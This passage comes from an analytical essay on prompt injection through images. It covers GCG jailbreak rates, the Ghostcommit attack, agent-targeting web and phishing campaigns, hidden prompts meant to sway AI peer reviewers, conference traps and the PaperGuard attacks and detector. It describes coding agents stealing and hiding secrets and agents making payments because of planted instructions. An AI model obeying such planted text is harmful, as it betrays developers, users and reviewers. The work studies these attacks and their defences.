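Part of the gap comes from requests that used GCG, a technique in which a program computes a string of characters to defeat a text model's refusals. These requests made up almost a quarter of the collection. On GPT-4o, they succeeded 76.4% of the time as text and 4.9% of the time as images. They account for more than half of the gap on GPT-4o and over a third of the gap on Claude. GCG is tuned to text, so it may well lose its effect when the words arrive as an image.

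But this can't be the whole explanation, because more than half of the collection consisted of jailbreaks in ordinary language, and their success rate on Claude still fell from 42.8% as text to 21% as images. On Qwen, the GCG requests worked about as well in images as in text. Models evidently differ in how their training carries over between text and images, so nobody can infer one model's behaviour from another's.

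On all four models, requests in the smallest text size succeeded least often. Success rates rose once the words became readable, then levelled off. Balakrishnan and colleagues also used two embedding models, programs that turn pictures and text into comparable vectors, to measure how far each picture was from its own text. Text sizes with a smaller average distance tended to have higher success rates, with correlations between distance and success ranging from −0.71 to −0.93.

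They suggest that this distance could help estimate how dangerous an image is or detect attacks while an agent is running. But the correlation is based on only twelve text sizes for each model, and it may show little more than that illegible words do not work. A defender would also need to know the attacker's text to measure the distance, which is easy in an experiment but not in practice.

#### What a filter would change

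The researchers switched off the provider's guardrails for GPT-4o, Claude and Mistral, and ran Qwen on their own computers. The figures therefore measure how well the models themselves refuse harmful requests. They leave out an image's main advantage for an attacker, its ability to get past a text filter.

A simple calculation indicates how much this could matter. Suppose that a filter catches a share c of the requests that arrive as text and none of those that arrive as images. Let s_text and s_image stand for the success rates without a filter. The image is then the better choice for the attacker when

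(1 − c) × s_text < s_image

which is the same as

c > 1 − s_image / s_text

Based on the figures in the table, images would succeed more often than text on GPT-4o only if the filter caught more than 78% of the text requests. The threshold is 54% for Claude, 11% for Mistral and just over 1% for Qwen, so even a poor text filter would make images more successful than text on the last two models. These are estimates that assume the filter is equally good at catching requests the model would answer and requests it would refuse anyway, which may well be wrong.

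A defence can shift risk from one medium to another. A company that installs a good text filter lowers the success rate of attacks in text but not of attacks in images. The company is safer overall, but its remaining attackers have more reason to use images. If it tests the filter only with text, the results will make its protection look better than it is.

#### Harmful requests and planted instructions

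The Cisco experiment tested jailbreaks, in which the user tells the model to follow the image. A planted instruction competes with the user's own request, so its success rate would probably be lower.

In another respect, planted instructions are harder for a model to refuse. The models in the experiment could refuse because the requests were obviously harmful, but many planted instructions are not. An extra quiz problem, a kind word about a supplier or a mention of a sale would be acceptable if the user had asked for it, so training against harmful requests gives a model no reason to refuse it, whether the instruction appears in text or in an image. The model can reject such an instruction only by recognising that it came from someone with no authority to give it.

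## Who the instruction must be hidden from, and what hiding costs

An image injection can fail even against a model that would follow it, because a person or a program may find the instruction first. The attacker only needs to hide it from observers who can stop the attack in time or punish it later, and how well it must be hidden depends on who those observers are.

### The possible observers

| Observer | What the observer normally examines | What is likely to escape |
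|---|---|---|
| The user | The picture on the screen, often briefly | Faint words and pixel perturbations |
| A colleague reviewing a code change | The changed lines of text | Anything inside an image file |
| An official enforcing a ban | A submitted file, often by searching its text | Words inside a figure |
| A platform's scanner | Every upload, but only in formats it can process | Content in other formats |
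| A later auditor | Saved records, with time and tools | Anything nobody saved |

Most demonstrations with faint words assume that the instruction must be hidden from the user, who has the page open and might notice a visible sentence addressed to an AI. Willison's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* reports that the browser maker Brave found that instructions a person could not see in a screenshot could steer AI browsers such as Perplexity's Comet. Brave warned that users signed in to a bank or email account could lose money or private data just by asking for a summary of a Reddit post.

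Many users would miss even a visible instruction. People often ask for a summary because they don't want to read the document, and someone who uploads a 60-page report is unlikely to study the small print in its charts. An attacker doesn't have to hide an instruction nearly as well from this user as from someone looking at a single picture.

Officials who enforce a ban, such as a conference's ban on hidden prompts in papers, are harder to escape. They know what they are looking for and can run the same search on every submission. Because they usually know who submitted each file, they can also impose a penalty, unlike a user who spots a strange sentence on an anonymous website.

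The scanner a platform uses to check content can itself be the attacker's target. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 article by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page for military glasses that contained a hidden prompt meant to make AI ad reviewers approve it. The attacker presumably hid the prompt from shoppers and human moderators, but needed the AI reviewer to read it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such a prompt fooled an ad reviewer in actual use.

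An instruction that goes unnoticed at first may still be found in a later audit, because the auditor can enlarge the image, increase its contrast or run the model on it again. But the auditor needs a copy of what the model received. If the image came from a website and the attacker has since replaced it, a text-only log may contain no trace of the instruction.

In many automated pipelines, nobody looks at the images. One example is DeepKeep's scenario, in which an AI agent retrieves a doctored image from a public code collection during routine work. Software that sorts invoices overnight would be another. In these cases, an attacker gains very little by hiding the instruction from people and can write it in large, clear letters, which models read most reliably. Adding even a cursory human check would catch careless attackers and push others towards fainter words that work less often.

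### An image in a code change

Programmers usually submit changes to a shared project as a pull request, which colleagues or AI tools can review before anyone adds the changes to the main version. In July 2026 the ASSET Research Group, a team of academic security researchers, demonstrated Ghostcommit, an attack on this process. According to Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026), the attacker's pull request contains a text file of project conventions and a PNG image. The text file refers AI coding agents to the image, which contains instructions to steal the project's secrets.

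Nothing happens when the reviewers accept the change. Later, a developer asks a coding agent for an ordinary new feature. The agent follows the conventions to the picture, reads the project's secret credentials and hides them in the new code. The developer sees the requested feature and approves it. According to Infortech's *Hackers are now hiding attack instructions inside images* (2026), the credentials then appear in the public code as a harmless-looking string of numbers, which the attacker can decode.

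The researchers also tested a pull request that contained the instruction to steal secrets as plain text. Two AI review tools, Cursor's Bugbot and CodeRabbit, immediately flagged it as a severe problem, Cyber Security News reports in *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images to Exploit AI Agents*. Both tools passed the version with the instruction in an image. CodeRabbit skips image files by default, and Bugbot reported no findings. Infortech adds that the result was the same when the researchers wrote "malicious prompt injection" and explicit instructions for the theft legibly in the image.

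Anyone who opened the picture could have read the words, so the attack depended on reviewers not opening it, rather than on faint lettering. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* quotes the researchers as writing, "Nobody looks at images". The simplest defence against this version would be a review tool that opens every new image, or at least alerts a person when it hasn't.

The attacker hides the result, rather than the instruction, from a second observer, the developer who approves the new feature. The developer could still stop the theft by asking why the feature needs a long, unexplained string of numbers.

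It is unclear how often anybody reviews a pull request carefully. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) describes AI review agents as routine gatekeepers and cites industry reports that they can handle 80% of pull requests in open-source projects without human involvement. *AI Code Reviewers Exploited by Image-Based Prompt Injection Attacks* (ThreatCluster, 2026) mentions a survey in which 73% of accepted pull requests in active projects had received no substantive review from a person or a bot. The 80% is an industry claim, and the 73% depends heavily on what counts as substantive. If either is roughly right, many code changes get almost no human review.

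Instructions that got past the reviewers did not always work. Malwarebytes reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet carried out the theft inside the coding tools Cursor and Antigravity, but refused inside Claude Code, Anthropic's own tool. Claude Code refused with every model the researchers tried. The researchers concluded that the software around the model mattered more than the model, because it determines which files to load and which conventions to trust. A company therefore cannot predict how its coding tool will behave by testing the model alone. Malwarebytes also recommends restricting agents' access to secrets, which would limit the damage even if nobody opened the picture.

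### How a ban changes the attacker's choice

Ghostcommit's authors moved the instruction into a picture because reviewers caught it as text. A ban that officials enforce only on text gives other attackers the same reason to switch, and a simple model shows how strong that reason is. Let s be the probability that an instruction works if nobody finds it, and d the probability that somebody finds it in time. Let G be the attacker's gain from success, and P the penalty for getting caught. On average, an attempt is then worth

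s(1 − d)G − dP

to the attacker. The first term is the gain multiplied by the probability that the instruction both escapes detection and works. The second is the expected penalty, which applies whether or not the instruction would have worked. ICML's rule has this feature, since it treats a hidden prompt as misconduct even if it fails.

Suppose the gain is 1 and the penalty is 2, and an instruction works 80% of the time as text but only 30% of the time in an image. Suppose also that good checks find 90% of instructions and poor ones find 10%. These numbers are invented for illustration.

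| Checks in place | Value of an attempt with text | Value of an attempt with an image |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.80 | +0.30 |
| Good for text, poor for images | −1.72 | +0.07 |
| Good for both | −1.72 | −1.77 |

Without checks, the attacker prefers text because it works more often. A ban alone doesn't change this, because an attacker who can't be caught faces no penalty. Good checks on text leave the image as the only attempt worth making, with a value of 0.3 × 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.07. With good checks on images too, neither kind of attempt is worth making.

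Checking only text is still worthwhile because it cuts the value of the best available attempt from 0.80 to 0.07, and many people would not risk a career for a gain that small.

The checks on images would not have to be nearly as good as those on text. An attempt stops being worthwhile once d exceeds

sG / (sG + P)

which is about 13% for the image in this example and 29% for text. The less reliable an attack is, the easier it is to deter. If inspectors always recognised a doctored figure when they examined one, they could deter this attacker by examining one submission in seven. Raising the penalty is a poor substitute for looking. With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed 2.7 times the gain, but with a 1% chance it would have to be almost 30 times the gain.

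The model assumes that whoever finds the instruction can also punish the person who planted it. This is realistic for a conference author or a known supplier, but not for a stranger with a disposable account. If the penalty P is zero, an attempt never has negative value. Better detection then makes each attempt less likely to succeed, but the stranger can try again. Deterrence is therefore of little use against instructions on anonymous web pages, and defenders have to rely on blocking them or limiting what the AI can do.

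The formula also holds only if detection comes early enough to prevent the gain. If an auditor finds the instruction later and the attacker keeps the gain, the formula becomes sG − dP, and the image in the example is worth 0.10 instead of 0.07. The formula leaves out the skill and time it takes to prepare an image, the cost of inspections and the harm of wrongly flagging honest people. Real attackers can only guess at s and d, and many people refrain from cheating because it is wrong.

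Perhaps the most important simplification is treating s and d as fixed. In practice, attackers can choose how visible to make the words, which changes both.

### What hiding costs in reliability

Nagaraja and colleagues measured this trade-off in their March 2026 study of GPT-4-turbo. When the words in a photograph were conspicuous, all twelve instructions worked in at least 73% of attempts, and two worked every time. When the words were less conspicuous, the highest success rate was 64% with one way of reducing the contrast and 25% with another. When the researchers blended the words into the picture pixel by pixel, the success rate never exceeded 10%, because the model often failed to detect the words.

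Shrinking the words had a similar effect. Even in a conspicuous colour, the smallest of five sizes produced no successes in 800 attempts, while the largest produced 303. But changing what the instruction said, while keeping its colour and position, raised the success rate from 41% to 64% without making the attack more visible.

With the same invented gain and penalty as before, an attack that works 64% of the time is worthwhile if the chance of detection is below 24%, while one that works 10% of the time needs a chance below 5%. Blending the words in so thoroughly makes sense only if it reduces the risk of detection enough to make up for the many failures, which it can't do for an attacker whom nobody is watching.

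Nagaraja and colleagues inferred stealth from low contrast and did not test whether viewers noticed the words, so an attentive person might have spotted them in some of the pictures behind the 64%. The trade-off has probably become less severe since GPT-4-turbo, because newer models are better at reading faint text. If so, the 10% figure is a poor guide to how well blended words work today.

Attackers who can calculate subtle changes to an image's pixels depend less on legible words. In *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that barely visible changes steered GPT-5 in 53% to 58% of tests and Gemini 2.5 in 73% to 81%, but Claude 4.5 in at most 8%.

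### When people and models read different words

Words in an image can become unreadable to AI models before they become unreadable to people, as İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues show in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (September 2026). They made 300 images in which two short texts occupy the same space. Sharp outlines form the letters of one text, and soft shading forms the letters of the other. Eric Lu, who designed the lettering, meant the outlines as a decoy for AI models and the shading as a message for people.

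Ten participants read both the outlined and the shaded text correctly in 96% of the images. Six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, read the outlined text correctly in 80% to 99.7% of cases. None read the shaded text in more than 1% of cases, even when the prompt explained that there were two texts and how to look for the second. When the researchers shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels, the outlines disappeared for both participants and models. The models then read the shaded text in 94% to 100% of cases, about as well as the participants.

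A model that inspects images at full size could miss words that an employee would see immediately. An assistant that received a much smaller copy might then read those words, though few systems shrink images as drastically as this experiment did.

Giving the scanner a more detailed prompt may not help. With such a prompt, the two Gemini models usually reported two texts per image, but the second was almost never correct. Across the models, the second text was mostly unrelated to the actual shaded words, which suggests the models invented it because the prompt required one. A scanner that also did this with ordinary pictures would produce false alarms while still missing real hidden instructions.

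İncidelen and colleagues tested whether models could read the words, not whether they would follow them, and used only one style of lettering. The participants had unlimited time and knew they were looking for text, so someone glancing at a figure would probably do worse. The study had few participants, but the gap between 96% and 1% is far too large for that to explain.

### What has turned up in real use

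There is good evidence that people outside research hide instructions for AI systems in text. Google searched for them in Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. At first, it found an overwhelming number of false positives, many from research papers and articles about prompt injection, and it used its Gemini model and human reviewers to help remove them, SecurityWeek reports. Most of the genuine cases seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual website owners, according to passages quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Some pages told AI assistants to delete all the files on a user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to work. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though this doesn't show how common they were.

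Other reports describe attackers who wanted money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler documented in July 2026. One used a fake documentation page for programmers, with hidden text telling AI agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. The other imitated a cryptocurrency service and told agents to treat the fake site as the authoritative one. When Zscaler ran its own agent on the first site with 26 different models, four made the payment. Two models rated the second site as legitimate, but only when they did not have the real site for comparison.

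Zscaler's tests show that such attacks can work, but not that these attacks succeeded. According to SC Media, the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the site requested. Zscaler suspects that the attacker kept the price low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. If so, the attacker was also hiding from payment-monitoring software, and concealing instructions in the web page would not have helped with that.

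In October 2026 the security company Barracuda described a phishing email that used hidden instructions to target the recipient's AI assistant as well as the recipient (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). The recipient saw what looked like an ordinary internal message with a password-protected attachment. If the recipient overlooked the message, the hidden instructions could make the assistant present it as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. The four hiding techniques it saw most often, including invisible styling and zero-width characters, all apply to text.

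There appears to be no publicly confirmed real-world attack in which the instruction was in an image. The best-known examples with images, from Riley Goodside's square to Ghostcommit, are demonstrations. The lack of confirmed attacks is only weak evidence that they do not happen, because the methods that find hidden text would usually miss them. Google searched the code of web pages and the text extracted from it, neither of which contains words drawn in a picture. A company whose assistant followed an instruction in an image might also attribute the result to an ordinary model error.

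A scanner that searched the web for instructions in images would raise false alarms, because it would also flag the many screenshots in security articles that show attackers' prompts. Unit 42 opens its article by asking AI agents not to run OCR on its pictures, presumably because they include such screenshots.

Attackers may also have little reason to use images yet, since hidden text is easier to produce and many sites and inboxes evidently still let it through. Under the deterrence model, image injections should appear first where text is checked strictly but images still reach the AI unchecked. Investigators looking for real cases would do better to start there than to search the web's text again.

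## Peer review, where hidden prompts are banned and papers contain figures

Conferences and journals have researchers review scientific papers before accepting them, and some reviewers now use language models to help. This gives authors a reason to hide instructions to the model in their papers. Major machine-learning conferences forbid this, but some authors have done it anyway. Researchers have also measured how doctored figures affect AI reviewers. Peer review is therefore a good place to compare text with images, although the known violations all involve text.

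### The hidden prompts of 2025

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that 17 papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before formal review, contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. The instructions were in white text on a white background, often in a tiny font, according to The Decoder's *Researchers hide prompts in scientific papers to sway AI-powered peer review*. TechSpot's *Researchers are hiding prompts in academic papers to manipulate AI peer review* reports that the papers came from 14 institutions in eight countries and were mostly about computer science.

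In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) counted 18 such papers. Ten contained instructions to write a positive review, three contained instructions to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three contained an outline for the whole review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Lin found no hidden prompts on four other preprint sites or in published papers.

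The count is a minimum, because an author could have hidden a prompt in the version sent to reviewers and removed it before posting the paper publicly. Lin also found the papers by searching for typical phrases, so these cases don't show whether other authors had already tried images.

One author defended the practice as a way to catch reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin objects that a real trap would not need to benefit the author, who could, for example, tell the model to review a completely different paper. The objection is convincing because following any of the 18 prompts would help the paper.

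### Did the prompts work?

In *Publish to Perish*, Collu and colleagues put one of the arXiv prompts into two papers that the ICLR conference had rejected. They asked GPT-4o to review each paper five times with the prompt and five times without it. With the prompt, the average rating rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other. GPT-4o also kept listing weaknesses, despite the prompt's instruction not to. The favourable reviews can't be attributed to the prompt, because GPT-4o was already very generous to both papers without it.

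A larger test covered five of the arXiv prompts, with four ways of asking for a review and ten repetitions of each request. Again, the prompts had no measurable effect (p = 0.83, meaning chance alone would often produce differences this large). A much longer prompt from earlier research did raise the ratings, and prompts that Collu and colleagues wrote themselves raised them further. Collu and colleagues suspect that the arXiv prompts failed because they conflicted with the reviewer's request and contained nothing to draw the model's attention. Lin similarly reports that hidden prompts made no difference when the user explicitly asked for criticism.

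Researchers who hid prompts in their papers in 2025 may therefore have risked their reputations for nothing, at least if their reviewers used GPT-4o. But better prompts worked on the same model, so a ban that applies only to successful attempts would mostly exempt people who write ineffective prompts. Searching for suspicious words is also a weak way to enforce a ban. When Collu and colleagues disguised the key words in one of their own prompts, its success rate fell only from 93% to 79%.

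### A hidden prompt in a figure

Violations have continued. In November 2026 the publisher Taylor & Francis retracted a biomechanics article that contained instructions to AI reviewers, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers* (Jones, 2026) reports that the article had appeared the month before with the instructions still in its text. Apparently the journal had either missed them or failed to act on them.

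Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes another case from the same month. Nick Brown, a researcher who looks for problems in published work, found a request for a good review in a preprint. The author had put it inside a graph, in tiny letters of exactly the same colour as the graph. Brown found it by searching the PDF for a single word and zooming in on the result. The journal version does not contain the request.

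This is the closest case to a real image injection in peer review so far, but it was still text. Brown's search worked because the file stored the letters as characters, so a filter on extracted text could have caught them too. A model given only a picture of the page could not have read the letters, because they were the same colour as their background. To escape a search like Brown's, the author would have had to turn the letters into pixels with at least slight contrast, which would also have made them easier for a person to see.

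### Conferences set traps of their own

ICML 2026 used hidden instructions against its reviewers. It had two policies on language models. One banned them, and the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish reviews, but not to judge the work. The organisers applied the ban only to reviewers who had chosen it or said either policy was fine.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the trap worked. For each paper, the organisers picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000. They added an instruction to the paper's PDF, not directly visible to a human reader, telling any language model to include both phrases in its review. If both appeared in a review by someone who had agreed not to use AI, a person checked that review.

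The trap caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. ICML deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers were among the offenders. It also removed 51 reviewers from the conference because the trap had caught more than half of their reviews.

In experiments shortly before the submission deadline, the trap worked more than 80% of the time on most models. Agarwal and colleagues say its success may have depended on how a model read the PDF. The experiments also used a harmless request to include two phrases, and a model might be more reluctant to follow an instruction to praise a bad paper.

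False accusations were very unlikely. Suppose that an ordinary review happens to contain 50 of the 170,000 phrases, a number invented for illustration. The chance that it contains both of the phrases chosen for its paper is then about

(50 / 170,000)² ≈ 1 in 12 million

With roughly 80,000 reviews in total, the organisers would expect well under one accidental match.

The trap was much worse at catching everyone who broke the rule. The method was public for almost the whole review period, and it mainly caught people who gave the PDF to a model and copied its answer. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, surveyed reviewers anonymously afterwards, and 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a language model. Some of them may only have polished their own writing, which the trap was not designed to catch.

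Of the surveyed reviewers under the permissive policy, 91.5% had used a language model, and 36.5% had used one in a way that even this policy forbade. An author who hides instructions in a figure therefore doesn't need a reviewer to break the rules, because a reviewer is allowed to upload the paper just to understand it, and the model will process whatever the figures contain.

#### Objections at NeurIPS

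The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), another large machine-learning conference, did something similar in 2026. It bans reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots because the papers are confidential. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the organisers hid instructions in the papers telling models to use telltale phrases, such as "The claims of the paper".

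Sören Auer, a computer scientist who reviewed for the conference, objected that a trap which presumes bad faith damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Auer had discovered a hidden prompt after converting a paper's PDF into a Word document, and initially rejected the paper, wrongly thinking that its authors had put the prompt there. Auer withdrew the accusation after finding a prompt in a second paper and seeing other reviewers discuss the matter online. The organisers say they have told reviewers who noticed the prompts not to penalise the papers, but a reviewer who noticed a prompt and never asked about it could still do so.

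Sara Atito, an AI researcher, found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and called the method a poor mechanism that leaves the bigger problems of peer review unsolved. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML and shared the method with NeurIPS, calls it "viable and feasible" and says researchers there overwhelmingly supported it.

Shah's method seems worthwhile, given how many reviewers it caught and how few it could have flagged wrongly. But its accuracy depends on rare phrases that differ from paper to paper. A human could easily write "The claims of the paper", so that phrase would be weak evidence by itself. Reviewers could avoid Auer's mistake if organisers told them that every paper may contain an official hidden instruction, and asked them to report what they find instead of acting on it. The official instructions also complicate enforcement against authors, because software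 that looks for hidden prompts would flag every paper unless the organisers ran it before adding their own.

### Text injections in PaperGuard

None of these cases shows what happens when the manipulation is in the pixels of a figure. In June 2026, Zhao, Khan and colleagues tested this in *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* with PaperGuard, a collection of 1,136 papers. ICLR supplied 605 of them, and the publisher F1000Research supplied the other 531, covering biomedicine and physics. All had been rejected or had received first reviews that leaned strongly towards rejection, so their scores had room to rise.

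The AI reviewer received the main text of a paper, along with its key figures if the model accepted images. It gave eight scores from 1 to 10, one for overall quality and the others for qualities such as originality and clarity. An attack succeeded if the overall score rose by at least 1 point. Zhao and colleagues also added up the changes in all eight scores. They give the largest possible change as 80 points, but eight scores between 1 and 10 can rise by a total of only 72. A total change of 8 means an average increase of one point per score.

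The first set of attacks added a written instruction to the beginning or end of the paper's text.

| Model | Success rate | Average rise, all eight scores added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 14.1 |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 6.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68% | 9.4 |
| Five open models | 46% to 76% | 4.2 to 10.0 |

The model with the 46% rate was a small one that often failed to produce a usable review, rather than a particularly secure one.

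The attacks worked mainly by removing criticism. On average, GPT-4o's reviews contained 1.4 fewer negative comments and only 0.1 more positive ones. A manipulated review might therefore look like an ordinary, rather mild one, without excessive praise to reveal the manipulation.

Collu and colleagues found that the arXiv prompts had no measurable effect on GPT-4o, but PaperGuard's injections succeeded against the same model 72% of the time. The set-up probably explains much of the difference. PaperGuard told its reviewers to cap a score at 7 if they found any notable weakness and to choose the lower score when in doubt, which left more room for a hidden instruction to raise the score. Many of its injections also told the model to keep to the required format, so they fit with the reviewer's request. The injections also reached the model as plain text, without the conversions that a PDF might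 go through.

The success rates may also be somewhat too high. The scores are whole numbers, so the smallest possible rise is 1 point, and a model might give a slightly different score when it reviews the same paper twice. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often an unchanged paper's score rose when the model reviewed it again. Such variation can't explain an average rise of 14 points on Claude, but it could account for some of the individual successes.

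Rewording an abstract to flatter the paper can also raise its scores without any instruction to the reviewer. A ban on hidden instructions does not cover this. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, reports that rewording a paper's abstract raised its rating by 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and by 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. This took about five minutes and cost about $1. PaperGuard's injections had effects of roughly similar size, raising each score by between 0.8 and 1.8 points on average on the three commercial models.

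### Perturbed figures in PaperGuard

The second set of attacks changed the pixels of a figure but not the text. Zhao and colleagues used three methods on three small open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Janus-Pro-7B and LLaVA-v1.5-7B. The eight scores together rose by an average of 9.2 to 14.1 points.

That is about as much as the text injections achieved on Claude, but the two results are not comparable. The attacker had full access to the small models' inner workings, which nobody outside Anthropic has for Claude. The figure tests also covered only 120 papers, compared with 1,136 for text. Zhao and colleagues give no success rate for figures to compare with the 80% for text. They call the changes to the figures imperceptible, but they don't report how large the changes were allowed to be or whether anyone looked for them.

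#### Do the figures work on other models?

An attacker without access to the reviewer's model could prepare a figure on a public model and hope that it also works on the reviewer's. The appendix tests this on three larger open models, where the doctored figures can be compared with the text injections because both sets of results use the same scale.

| Model that reviewed the paper | Written instruction in the text | Figure altered by the more transferable method | Figure altered by the subtler method |
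|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 7.1 | 8.5 to 8.9 | 5.8 to 6.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.9 | 8.0 to 8.2 | 5.3 to 5.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 10.0 | 7.4 to 7.7 | 5.0 to 5.2 |

Each number is the average rise in the sum of the eight scores, and the ranges cover two small models on which the attacker prepared the figures. The better of the two methods did about as well as written instructions on two of the models and somewhat worse on the third. This is the strongest evidence in PaperGuard that checking only the text of a paper is not enough, though it would be stronger if both kinds of attack had used the same papers.

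The appendix includes no test of doctored figures on Claude, GPT-4o or any other commercial model, and most reviewers probably use one of those. The figures' success on larger open models makes success on commercial ones more plausible, but it doesn't show how often they would work there.

Resizing and compressing the figures, as document software often does, left about 73% of the effect. PaperGuard did not test software that draws an entire PDF page as one image, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems do. The figure then takes up only part of the image, and the model may receive it at a much lower resolution. This could weaken the effect considerably, or the effect could persist.

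#### Words written in a figure

The simplest attack through a figure is to write the instruction in it, which takes no technical skill and no access to any model. PaperGuard includes someone who adds a figure containing instructions among its possible attackers, but reports no success rate for this attack. Its success rates of up to 80% all come from instructions in the text of the paper under review, even for models that also received the figures.

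This gap is unfortunate because an author who might have used white text in 2025 is more likely to type a sentence into a chart than to compute a perturbation. Experiments with other kinds of images suggest that models sometimes follow such sentences. It remains unclear how often an AI reviewer would do so, since it must also process a long paper and a detailed review form.

PaperGuard also measures scores, which conferences' AI reviews do not necessarily include. AAAI adds an official AI review to the human ones, but the AI reviews contain no scores, according to Lin. In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that if a score changes while the science stays the same, the AI reviewer is sensitive to something other than the science, but this does not show that the conference's decision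 would change.

### Finding manipulated papers without accusing honest authors

The easiest defence is to warn the model. Zhao and colleagues told AI reviewers that a paper might contain hidden instructions and that they should ignore them. The success rate of text injections fell from 72% to 68% on GPT-4o and from 95% to 90% on Gemma, and stayed at 95% on a small Qwen model. The warning hardly worked, and it penalised honest authors by lowering the scores of clean papers by 2.8 to 4.1 points.

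Their own detector does better. It splits a paper into passages and figures and compares each one with a library of known attacks. A language model then checks whether the closest matches are real instructions or something else, such as a discussion of attacks in a security paper.

For text, the detector found 93% of the manipulated papers in the main test and flagged no clean ones. It also found the hidden prompts in all 17 of Lin's papers whose source files were available. An AI judge based on GPT-4o found them in 11 of the 17, and a commercial moderation service, built to catch things like hate speech, found them in none.

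Zhao and colleagues report in their appendix that the detector wrongly flagged 2% of clean papers in a test with computer-generated attack strings and 5% in a test with reworded instructions, though they advertise it as producing no false positives. At these rates, it would wrongly flag about 480 or 1,200 of the 23,918 papers submitted to ICML 2026's main track if all of them were clean. In another test, the detector flagged none of 30 clean papers about attacks on AI, but a detector that wrongly flags almost 10% of such papers would still have a 5% chance of the same result.

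#### What 0.10 means

The detector found 90.32% of manipulated figures. The results table lists its false positive rate as 0.10, which could mean 10% or 0.1%. According to the text, 1.00 in the same column means 100%, which suggests that 0.10 means 10%. But the text also describes this detector's rate as "near-zero" and another detector's rate, also listed as 0.10, as "modest".

The detector's accuracy helps to settle the matter. Accuracy is the share of all cases, manipulated and clean, that the detector classifies correctly:

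accuracy = p × R + (1 − p) × (1 − F)

Here p is the share of cases that are manipulated, R is the share of those that the detector finds, and F is the false positive rate. If F were 10%, the detector would correctly classify 90.32% of manipulated cases and 90% of clean ones. Its accuracy would then lie between those two numbers for any p, but the table gives 93.5%. If F is 0.1% and two thirds of the cases are manipulated, as in the test design Zhao and colleagues describe, the accuracy is 93.5%.

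So the figure probably means 0.1%, even though the column as a whole suggests 10%. This is uncertain because the table's other two rows don't fit that test design under either reading. A conference that wants to use the detector should ask for the raw counts first.

The answer matters a lot at ICML's scale. It also matters whether the rate applies to papers or to single figures, since the test checked figures one at a time. If a paper has k figures and the detector errs on each one independently, the chance of falsely flagging the paper is 1 − (1 − F)^k. The table below shows how many papers the detector would flag if all 23,918 were clean.

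| False positive rate | If it applies to each paper | If it applies to each figure, with eight figures per paper |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 24 | about 190 |
| 10% | about 2,400 | about 13,600 |

Suppose 1% of papers are manipulated and the detector's rates apply to papers. The detector would then find about 216 of the 239 manipulated papers. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would also flag about 24 honest papers, so nine out of ten accusations would be correct. With a rate of 10%, it would flag almost 2,400 honest papers, and only about one accusation in twelve would be correct.

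Even 24 false alarms would be too many if the conference rejected flagged papers automatically. ICML could have a person check every review its trap caught, because anyone could read the two phrases. The chairs can also read an instruction written in a figure once a detector has flagged it. A perturbed figure may look exactly like an unaltered one, so the person checking it would have little evidence beyond the detector's output. That kind of flag could justify asking the author for the data and code behind the figure, or having the paper reviewed without AI, but it should not be enough to reject the paper.

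## What steered answers do to the people who rely on them

Somebody can compare an inflated review score with other reviews, but most people who ask an AI model about a picture get only a few sentences of prose. An outsider who doctors the picture may be able to slant those sentences while keeping them relevant and plausible. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues measured how well this works on several models in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (2025). Other researchers have measured how slanted answers affect people, but they used chatbots with hidden instructions, not doctored pictures.

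### One chart, several answers

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user shows LLaVA a chart of a share price that drops sharply near the end and asks how the drop could affect investor confidence. Given the original chart, LLaVA answers that investors may worry about the company's prospects and hesitate to invest. Given a copy altered to make its answers positive, it says the drop could be an opportunity to buy at a lower price. A second altered copy makes it add that Bitconnect, a cryptocurrency venture, might withstand such a drop, and a third makes it include a link chosen by the attacker.

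A human analyst might give either of the first two answers, so a user who gets only one of them has little reason to suspect anything. The positive answer is harmful because someone with a stake in the share price may have chosen it. A copy doctored to give a negative slant changed the answer little, since the question was already about bad news.

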